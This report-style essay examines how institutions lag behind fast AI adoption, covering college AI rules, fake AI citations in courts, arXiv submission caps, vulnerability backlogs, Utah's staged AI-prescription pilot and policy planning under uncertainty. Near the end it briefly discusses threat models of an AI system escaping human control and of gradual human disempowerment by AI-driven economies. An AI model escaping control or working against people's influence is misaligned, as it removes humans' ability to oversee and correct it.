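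The forecast also depends on which quarter is used as the final one. Equitable Growth gives 62% for May 2026. Using that figure instead of August's raises the forecast for 2028 from 75% to 80% if the ceiling is 100%, but leaves it at about 65% if the ceiling is 65%.

By August 2027, the highest and lowest curves will be about five points apart, at 68% and 63%. That is more than sampling error would normally explain, although the economists' revisions have moved the series by as much. The ceiling could also rise if a cheaper or more reliable product persuaded people who would never have used the present ones, and no curve fitted to past data would have predicted that.

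### What to track

Even a perfect forecast of the number of users would leave out most of what employers and governments want to know. Hours of use are more informative. Equitable Growth reports that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them. If that share rose quickly while the number of users stayed flat, AI would be changing work in a way that adoption rates don't measure. The economists plan to update these figures with each round of their survey.

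Some members of LEAP pointed out that hours of use can be a misleading measure once AI works well on its own. An analyst might spend four hours a week writing reports with a chatbot, which is 10% of a 40-hour week. If an agent later writes the same reports after ten minutes of instructions, her use falls to 0.4% of the week, although AI now does far more of the work.

Counting the tasks that people hand over entirely would therefore also be useful. The Real-Time Population Survey can't distinguish between AI helping a person with a task and AI replacing them. An employer could do so by taking 200 invoices a month and recording how many AI processed without anyone correcting them and how many a person still checked. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend separating tasks by how much damage a mistake would do, since people's willingness to hand over restaurant bookings is a poor guide to whether they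 will hand over prescriptions. The growing share of complete tasks that people delegate to Claude is an early measure of this kind, but it covers only one company's users.

Rule changes show when an institution has made a decision. A university might replace take-home essays with oral exams, or an insurer might agree to cover mistakes made by an AI system. A useful record of each change includes its date, how long the tool had already been in common use, and whether the new rule permits or restricts it. In radiology, the number of hospitals that let software clear normal scans without a doctor's review would have been a better guide to jobs than any accuracy score.

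These measures would give little warning of a sudden break, which would probably begin inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and whether it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They think either would be a reason to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. Either could happen while working hours, delegated tasks and rules outside those companies looked much the same as the year before.

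## Where use of AI has run ahead of institutions

Colleges, courts, scientific archives and software projects all depend on people who check what others produce. In all four, people began using AI faster than the institution could change its rules or find more checkers.

### Colleges

At Middlebury College, the share of students using AI for academic work rose from under 10% in early 2023 to about 39% by that autumn, and later passed 80%, according to Contractor and Reyes. Middlebury was not unusually early, since 56% of American students in a national survey that autumn had already used AI on assignments or exams. A college that wrote its rules in the summer of 2023 would have based them on the spring, when few students used AI, but many were using it by the time the rules applied in the autumn.

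When Contractor and Reyes surveyed Middlebury students, the college already had rules on AI and offered students a free chatbot. But 19.2% of students misunderstood the rules, which would be about 530 of the 2,760 enrolled, and only 31.3% knew how to cite AI properly. Counting colleges with AI policies can therefore overstate how prepared colleges are.

Good rules are also hard to write, because students use the same chatbot to help them learn and to do work they would otherwise learn from. Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates and instructors sort academic tasks into those where AI mainly works with the student, such as giving feedback, and those where it mainly does the work. Among AI users at Middlebury, an average of 56.0% used it for each task in the first group and 45.4% for each task in the second. A ban forbids both uses, and a teacher who allows AI for explanations can't easily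 tell whether a student also used it to write the answer.

Bans would also affect some students more than others. Students with below-average grades used AI more than those with better grades (87.1% compared with 80.3%). A ban would hurt these students most if AI helps them understand the material, but they may have the most to gain from one if AI does their work for them.

Some law schools have chosen to ban AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that Berkeley Law now bars it for most coursework. Yet in a summer 2026 survey, 96% of summer associates (law students with temporary jobs at law firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A school may have good reason to make students analyse a case unaided, but if it teaches nothing about AI, they will learn to use it at work, where their mistakes can harm a client.

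### Courts

Most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to an industry report that Hicks cites. People who represent themselves use the same tools, often because they can't get a lawyer. The best-known danger is that a language model may invent a court case with a plausible name and citation, an error researchers call a "hallucination".

Courts were dealing with fake AI-generated citations within about seven months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented.

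Little data existed on how often this happened until April 2025, when Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives an early count of 129 cases in 12 countries. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the count at 2,334 by late November 2026. Some of that eighteenfold rise must come from Charlotin finding older cases and more people sending him new ones.

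Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so fakes that nobody caught are missing. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

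Individual courts responded first, with differing rules. In Florida, several local courts required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that they had checked its work. In May 2026, nearly three years after Castel's ruling, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) decided that a single statewide rule would be better for the courts and the people who use them. Anyone who signs a filing now vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and a judge can impose sanctions if this is false. Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) reports that the court overrode the earlier local orders.

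Florida's rule makes the person filing a document responsible for checking it, which saves the judge work. It applies however a lawyer found the citation, so nobody has to decide whether a search engine with an AI summary counts as AI. The local rules illustrate what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people unprotected. Florida's local courts acted early, and the state's highest court later had to undo their rules. By then, courts around the world had dealt with more than a thousand cases of invented material.

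The number of new cases in the database has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring its total to about 200. That projection probably exaggerates the fall, because some recent rulings may not have reached him yet. The decline began before Florida's rule could have had much effect, and the rule covers only one state. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the number of cases was never very large, "all things considered".

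Subtler mistakes may be replacing the invented cases. Hicks describes how Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The briefs cite real cases, so a search for invented citations won't catch these errors. Judges and opposing lawyers have to read closely to find them, and the client may never learn that a better argument existed.

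### Scientific papers

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check submissions and reject those that don't meet its standards. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two, so growth sped up from about 10% a year to about 40%.

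Some of the growth in paper submissions reflects worthwhile research, because AI helps careful researchers write code and analyse data, and AI itself has become a much more popular subject. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September (Avasthi, 2026). But moderators also report many papers with little substance, and cases where authors have split a single study into several papers.

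arXiv noticed the problem by autumn 2025 and has changed its rules repeatedly since, as Gault (2026) describes.

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review elsewhere |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, where an academic email address used to be enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI text face a one-year ban |
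| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

The ban mainly catches careless authors. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites evidence such as a chatbot's leftover question about whether the author would like any changes, or a note to replace made-up figures with real ones. An author who deletes these before submitting is unlikely to be caught. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March and grew by about another third by September.

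September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault's outlet in a statement that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait for days or weeks. Moderators could already limit individual authors at their discretion, but the October cap applies to everyone. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

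Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose 4% in October, the cap's first month, to a record 42,152. This increase is close to the average monthly growth since March, so the cap had no obvious effect on the total.

One likely reason is that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large research groups would take turns submitting. Suppose 90 people submit one paper a month and 10 people submit five, for a total of 140. A monthly cap of two per person reduces this to 110. But if each of the 10 has two co-authors who don't otherwise submit, the three can submit all five papers between them, and the total is 140 again.

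The total also can't show whether the cap has helped moderators. If the cap stopped a few people from submitting ten bad papers each, while many others submitted one decent paper, moderators might have an easier month even with record submissions. Waiting times and rejection rates would be better measures.

Avasthi objects that arXiv has made the amount of science it records depend on how much time its volunteers have. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days, and the cap restricts that person as much as a spammer. Even rejected papers count towards the limit. These are real drawbacks, but as long as a person has to look at every paper, an author who submits many papers delays other authors' work, and a cap at least spreads the delay more fairly.

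Two of arXiv's other measures, requiring peer review for review articles and for anything an author submits after a ban, leave the checking to reviewers at journals and conferences, who are also short of time. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) describes a dispute at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after a record number of submissions. Researchers considered the process unfair, while the conference said some culling was necessary after an influx of badly written AI-generated work.

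### Software repairs

AI tools have also made it much easier to find flaws in software. People recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

The people who maintain a program notice this quickly, because somebody has to read each new report of a flaw. A maintainer then has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Many widely used programs are free, and their maintainers may be volunteers with other jobs.

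Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were marked as fixed. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But even if five times as many had been fixed, nearly four in five would still be open.

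Maintainers don't have to treat every flaw as urgent, because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If the same share applied to the ledger, attackers would exploit about 70 of its flaws, but nobody can be sure in advance which ones. The share has barely changed while the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, so attackers are exploiting more than twice as many as before.

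### Why the backlog appears suddenly

In each of these cases, AI made something much easier to produce, but a person still had to check or repair it. A researcher can draft a paper in an afternoon, while a moderator needs about as long as before to see whether it contains anything new. Somebody else has to do the extra checking, so the person who produces more bears little of the burden.

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and its reviewers can check 120. Submissions then double over two years at a steady rate, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

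| Month | Papers submitted that month | Papers waiting | Months needed to check those waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 119 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 141 | 70 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 168 | 290 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 200 | 688 | 5.7 |

For the first six months, the reviewers have enough spare time to handle all the growth in submissions, and the editor has no reason to worry. A year later, authors wait more than two months. Submissions grew steadily, by just under 3% every month, but the editor may remember a sudden flood of papers because the reviewers suddenly ran out of spare time.

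Even if submissions stop growing in month 24, 200 papers still arrive every month and the backlog grows by 80 a month. A cap of 120 submissions a month would stop that growth but leave the 688 papers already waiting. To clear them within a year without a cap, the journal would need to check 257 papers a month, more than twice what it can manage now. If it had hired reviewers as submissions rose, it would have needed to check only 200 a month.

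The table assumes that papers arrive at an even pace. Real submissions come in bursts, so delays begin before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and checks of random length, the average time from a paper's arrival to its decision is

time = 1 / (c − s)

Here c is the number of papers that reviewers can check per month and s is the number submitted, which must be smaller than c. With c at 120, the average wait is 1.5 days when authors submit 100 papers a month, 3 days at 110 and 15 days at 118. The wait grows tenfold while submissions rise by 18%. An editor would get some warning from tracking how long authors wait, but would see nothing alarming in the number of submissions alone.

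Real institutions rarely let a queue grow indefinitely. Reviewers may read faster and less carefully, a conference may reject papers after a glance, and some authors give up. This keeps the queue short but lowers the quality of checking, which is much harder to measure than the queue's length. The anger at ICLR suggests that some authors believe the quality of reviewing there has already fallen.

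Colleges are different because the number of students limits the number of essays, so teachers have no more to mark than before. But an essay is now weaker evidence of what a student can do, so teachers need another kind of check, which usually takes longer. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 120 students would take 30 hours of a teacher's time. In colleges, the shortage of teachers' time therefore makes grades less reliable, and there is no visible queue to prompt anybody to act.

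### A citation checker that was ready early

One organisation did adapt before the surge. Free Law Project, an American non-profit founded in 2010, runs CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. In April 2024, ten months after Castel's ruling and a year before Charlotin started counting, it launched a service that checks all the citations in a brief at once against more than 18 million in the archive and flags any it can't find. Hicks' account comes from Free Law Project itself, which naturally speaks well of its own tools, but the early launch date matters more here.

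Free Law Project could move quickly because it had spent years collecting the records it needed. It also didn't have to persuade a faculty, a legislature or a group of volunteers to change how they worked. Most importantly, a computer can look up whether a citation matches a known case, so the service could detect fake citations as easily as AI produced them. Formal proof checkers do something similar for mathematics. arXiv's moderators have no such tool, because deciding whether a paper adds anything to its field takes judgement.

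The service can't do all of a court's checking, however. A citation it flags may belong to a real case missing from the archive, so someone still has to look it up. The service also doesn't show whether a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for. Free Law Project is building a free tool to identify decisions that later courts have overturned or weakened, and more than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped create a test for it. But a lawyer who knows the client still has to judge whether an argument is good.

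Having the service ready did not prevent the surge either. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database came to light after the service launched, because people who file documents have to know it exists and choose to use it. The bulk version is meant for software developers, and the free web page checks only one citation at a time. Someone who trusts a chatbot enough to file its work unread is unlikely to check forty citations that way.

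Free Law Project now also lets people connect CourtListener to an AI assistant, so that the assistant looks up real cases while it writes. This is less work for the user, who sets up the connection only once. Charlotin credits better tools for this year's fall in invented citations, and this kind of lookup may be part of that improvement if many legal AI products work this way.

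## How to plan for fast adoption, and the case against

A court, college or employer that waits for clear evidence before acting will be late by its lead time, which is the time between deciding to act and having a working rule, course or system. A lead time of three years does little harm when use of a tool grows slowly, but when use grows fast, nearly everyone may have formed habits before the rule takes effect.

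### One lead time late

Suppose every teacher in a district will eventually use an AI tool, and adoption follows an S-curve. The school board decides to act when 10% of teachers use the tool, then needs three years to write a policy and train staff. At 10% adoption, the ratio of users to non-users is 1 to 9, or 0.111. Over a lead time of L years, that ratio grows by a factor of exp(r × L), where r is the growth rate.

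If r is 0.3 a year, the ratio grows by a factor of exp(0.9), or 2.46, to 0.273, so 21.5% of teachers use the tool when the policy arrives. If r is 1.5, the ratio grows by a factor of exp(4.5), or 90, to 10, so 90.9% of teachers already use the tool by then, even though the board worked just as quickly.

| Lead time | Adoption when the policy arrives, r = 0.3 | Adoption when the policy arrives, r = 1.5 |
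|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.0% | 33.2% |
| 2 years | 16.8% | 69.1% |
| 3 years | 21.5% | 90.9% |

The result depends only on r multiplied by L, so a board facing growth five times as fast would have to finish its policy in about seven months, instead of three years, to have it ready at the same 21.5%.

The same calculation can show when to start planning. Suppose a board needs three years to prepare a policy and wants it ready when half the teachers use the tool. If r were 0.3, the board could wait until adoption reached 29%. If r were 1.5, it would have to start at 1.1%, when nobody can tell from the data whether a fifth of teachers or all of them will eventually use the tool.

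Both growth rates are realistic. At Middlebury College, AI use rose from under 10% of students to 82.5% in about two years, which implies an r of at least 1.9 if all students will eventually use it. Under the same assumption, use among American adults has grown at an r of only 0.32 since August 2024. But 45% of adults were using AI by that month, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the fastest growth came earlier. A single growth rate is therefore a simplification, and institutions may need to act fastest early in adoption, when they have the least data.

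### When early preparation is worth the cost

An institution that starts early may prepare for something that never happens. Early preparation is worth the cost if

(1 − p) × W < p × D

Preparing for fast adoption is worthwhile if p is greater than W / (W + D), where p is the chance that use will spread so fast that an institution that waits will be late. D is the damage from being late that preparation would prevent, and W is what the institution would waste by preparing if use spread more slowly.

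A college might spend $40,000 of staff time now on new exams, which would be wasted if few students end up using AI. If use spreads and the college isn't ready, disputed grades and hurried replacement exams would cost it $200,000 more than preparing would have. The college should prepare if it thinks the chance of fast adoption is above 40/240, or one in six. At a chance of 30%, the expected waste from preparing is $28,000 and the expected extra cost of waiting is $60,000.

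A smaller step is justified at a much lower chance. If the college spends $5,000 to try the new exams in two courses, and this would prevent half the damage, the threshold is 5/105, or just under 5%. If a hasty ban would do $250,000 of harm by keeping students from a useful tool that posed little threat to grades, the threshold is 250/450, or 56%. So the college could be right to start testing new exams this year even if banning AI would be a mistake.

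The inequality works best where people can estimate p from experience, as a college can by looking at other colleges, and it works badly for catastrophes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe have neither. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this kind of comparison to justify almost any precaution by assuming a large enough harm. If D is a trillion dollars, a one-in-a-million chance justifies spending $1 million, and nobody can tell that chance from one in a billion.

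### RAND's advice for an unknown date

Sarma and colleagues ask what governments should do given that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Language models drafted most of their RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

The argument for planning as if AGI were close is that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have hired experts and built testing and monitoring systems sooner than necessary, but they can use them in the meantime.

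The case against is that money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems. Rules that come too early also tend to favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, over start-ups and open-source developers. They may also stop people from using today's AI for defence. These harms are easier to overlook than a disaster, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

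Without choosing between these positions, Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether AGI came in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different kind of AI. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, a way to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Other measures depend on the timing. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, for example, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Officials should state their assumptions about timing openly so that they can revisit them.

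The researchers also think that different policies should respond to different evidence.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, skills and computing infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to build, and stopping and restarting is costly |
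| Jobs and retraining | When data show changes in employment, wages or productivity | Governments can measure the changes and adjust their response |

For safety, governments need access to the most advanced models before the public gets them. A government that waited for adoption figures would learn of the danger too late.

Waiting for a change to appear in the jobs data brings back the lead-time problem, as Sarma and colleagues recognise. Better unemployment insurance, more retraining places, and benefits that workers keep when they change employers all take years to legislate and set up. Governments should therefore create them in advance and expand them once job losses appear. Even that may not be enough if AI quickly takes over a wide range of office work, because retrained workers might find no comparable jobs.

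### Resilience, evidence and wider use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, yet much of their advice is the same. Their main recommendation is resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Regulators can't easily identify AI's risks in advance, because those risks depend so much on how people use it. Lawsuits help, but victims often can't prove what caused the harm. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. For a bank, that might mean keeping enough people who can process payments when its AI system fails.

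Narayanan and Kapoor propose some measures that should help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report harmful incidents, and more technical expertise in government. They also want to encourage defenders, including developers who have to protect their software, to use AI. They treat separately the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The main example is promoting competition by releasing models that anyone can download. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

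The two camps disagree about whether to restrict access to the most capable models. People who expect an intelligence explosion would rather keep these models in a few hands, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that a society relying on one or two models would be exposed to all their weaknesses. A government can hire people who can test AI systems without settling this argument. The agreement on hiring testers is less independent than it looks, because RAND's researchers cite Narayanan and Kapoor and thank both Narayanan and Kokotajlo for feedback.

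Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat better evidence as a policy goal. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI, for instance. The AI Incident Database, a public list of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it mostly contains failures that journalists found interesting. Governments could fund research on actual use and require companies to report how people use their products and how the products fail. When choosing between two policies, officials could also count the useful evidence each would produce as a benefit.

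Good rules can also help people adopt a tool. In 2000, the US ESIGN Act made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Rules hinder adoption when they treat a whole field as dangerous. For example, a rule that classes all insurance AI as "high-risk" puts the same burden on reading scanned forms, which is harmless, as on refusing claims, which is serious.

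Narayanan and Kapoor base part of their case for helping adoption on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that countries gain more power from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their economy than from inventing it or dominating its most glamorous industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to how widely American firms adopted machine-based manufacturing, with the help of many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in some branches of electronics, but the United States trained more people who could apply computers across the economy.

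On this argument, a government should worry less about having the best AI laboratory than about whether its nurses, accountants and mid-sized manufacturers can use AI well. That would be a concern for Germany, France and Italy, where workers spend less than a third as much of their time using AI as Americans do. But there are few historical cases, and the countries in them differed in many other ways. The cases also concern technologies that turned out to be very useful, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether a particular AI product is worth buying.

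### Utah's permission in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system prescribe acne treatment to adults without a visit to a doctor. Nolla Health, the company behind it, asks patients to fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne.

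Nolla gets more freedom as evidence builds up. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
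| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To move up a stage, Nolla has to get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

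With 100 patients, the target for agreement is a fairly good test. If doctors would agree with only 90% of the system's prescriptions, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. The target for adverse events is a much weaker test. If no patient has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients, or 0.6% after 500, at the usual 95% confidence level. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so the system could make them several times as common and still pass. This is tolerable for acne, but the same thresholds would be far too low for a drug that can kill.

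The stages also limit how much work doctors have to do. The first 100 patients require 200 reviews. If Nolla later issued 5,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would require only 500. But rare mistakes would be harder to find. If three of those 5,000 prescriptions were dangerous, the sample would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. If it missed all three, doctors would learn of the danger only when a patient reported a problem.

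The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. The permission ends in October 2027 unless Utah extends it. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, or advertise the pilot as an endorsement by the state. A patient who suffers physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive.

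Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions under federal law, such as whether the app is a medical device that needed Food and Drug Administration approval before launch.

Utah had more trouble with an earlier pilot, in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists oversaw it, none of them a doctor. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. Before launching the acne pilot, Nolla worked with the Utah Medical Board, and dermatologists outside the company reviewed the design. Consulting them must have lengthened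 the preparation, but a public fight with the state's doctors could have caused a longer delay.

The acne pilot has no results yet. Its first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, so it could not reach the third stage before 28 December 2026.

### Other ways to be less late

Regular measurement lets an institution start sooner. If the school board surveyed teachers every term and acted when 2% of them used the tool, it would start a little over a year earlier at an r of 1.5. Its policy, which takes three years to prepare, would then take effect at 65% adoption instead of 91%. If the board also cut its lead time to one year, the policy would take effect at 8%. At 2% adoption, a survey of 500 teachers would find about ten users, enough to show that use has begun.

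Review dates let an institution issue a rule before it is sure of the details, which shortens the lead time. But a yearly review may be too slow. At an r of 1.5, adoption doubles from 10% to 20% in six and a half months, while at 0.3 it takes 2.7 years. A board could therefore promise to review its policy after a year or when use doubles, whichever comes first. It should also decide what happens if the review doesn't take place, since most rules stay in force by default, while Utah's permission lapses.

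Spare checking capacity gives institutions more time before a backlog forms. In the earlier example of a journal whose submissions double in two years, enough reviewers to handle 120 papers a month could keep up for about six months, and enough to handle 140 could keep up for almost a year. To avoid the waste of paying people to sit idle, a journal could keep a list of retired reviewers willing to help, and a court could train clerks from other departments to check citations. Institutions have to arrange this before the surge, because experienced staff will have no time to train anyone once the queue has formed.

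Training is slow to organise, so it benefits most from an early start. Lessons on one product's menus soon go out of date, but a teacher who has learned to ask what a pupil can do without the tool, or a lawyer who has learned to read every case before citing it, can use that habit with later products. Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for public money in AI literacy and workforce training. They expect private firms to spend too little on both because the benefits go to everyone. For example, an employer that trains a clerk well may lose her to a competitor.

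### How these plans could go wrong

Early rules often rest on categories that stop making sense. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of laws that separate fully automated decisions from all others. In the second stage of Utah's pilot, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a doctor reads each one within days. A law that counted this as fully automated would burden Nolla as heavily as a company with no doctors, giving companies little reason to pay for later reviews.

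An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can last, but it makes planning harder for everyone who must follow it. A clinic may not redesign its appointments around a permission that could end in a year. Expiry dates therefore suit trials better than basic duties. Florida's rule that whoever files a document vouches for its citations needs no expiry date, because it makes sense whatever tool the filer uses.

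Planning for fast adoption is also wasteful if use soon levels off. If a tool's ceiling is 20%, then 10% adoption is the halfway point, and after three more years with r at 1.5, adoption would be 19.8%. A district that had prepared for 90.9% would have trained more than four times as many teachers as it needed. The fall in American work use in August 2026 is a reminder that this could happen, although a change in the survey explains it better. The district could reduce the risk by training a fifth of its teachers first and the next group only when use passes 15%. If adoption turned out to be fast, the district would be a little late, but far less so than if it had trained nobody.

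Officials who believe that everyone will soon use AI may feel pressure to buy whatever is on sale. New York City released a chatbot for businesses without enough testing, and it told some of them to break the law. But waiting has risks too, because people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare, and nobody in government is responsible for the answers. An agency could prepare without buying anything by testing popular chatbots' answers about its rules, publishing corrections, and putting its guidance into a form that software can read accurately.

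Expecting rapid adoption can also make an institution dependent on AI. If a hospital expects AI to read its scans within five years, it may stop training people to read them, and then it will need the AI whether or not it works well. A sensible plan for fast adoption would include keeping enough skilled people that the institution can refuse a tool or stop using it.

The most serious objection, from people who expect an abrupt change, is that surveys every term, pilots in stages and yearly reviews depend on next year resembling this one. AI resolved a third of mathematics' most-discussed open problems within six months, and a similar jump in AI research could make a twelve-month pilot out of date before it ended. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin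 at once with whatever they can finish quickly and monitor AI far more often than once a year.

Some preparations for ordinary adoption would also help in a crisis. A government with its own AI experts would understand a warning sooner, and a hospital whose staff can work without AI could switch it off. But none of this would stop a highly capable system that had escaped human control, and years of success with ordinary tools might make officials too confident. Governments therefore need a separate emergency plan that specifies who can suspend a system within hours and which services must keep running without it. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which defence officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

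### Losing influence without a break

A society could also adapt to every new tool and still end up worse off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI systems conspired to seize power.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people. People influence both openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because both depend on them. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose both their wages and their power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to respond to what its citizens wanted.

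Each step towards that point could be sensible for whoever took it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to a faster rival. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but few such requirements apply when they use AI. Citizens might try to protect themselves through politics, but AI companies could spend part of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lost power in one area, they would thus find it harder to keep it in another.

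People might not notice that they were losing influence over the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose consumers direct 70% of spending today, their spending grows by 2% a year, and the economy grows by 10% a year because AI systems increasingly trade with one another. After 20 years, people would spend about 50% more than they do now, but their share of spending would have fallen to about 15%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute form, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. They believe this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

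*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, adds that until now, a culture that made its members unable to support themselves could not last long. If AI did the work, ideas that were bad for people could spread without that limit.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind, but unconvincing. It argues that people never really controlled how their societies developed, and that AI is becoming cheap to copy, so many people may own it and keep one another in check. It also points out that an individual has always been nearly powerless against everyone else combined, yet societies rarely gang up on people who have committed no crime. The post argues that there is no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to join forces against humans.

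The point about joining forces is only a partial answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who say competition could cause the harm without any conspiracy. The point about ownership is stronger. If most people owned a share of the AI economy, they would have income and influence without wages. But they would depend on courts and governments to protect their shares, and would have less bargaining power if that protection failed. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners keep control, and the danger is that a few people gain power over the rest. If the systems don't, society faces the older problem of AI that disobeys.

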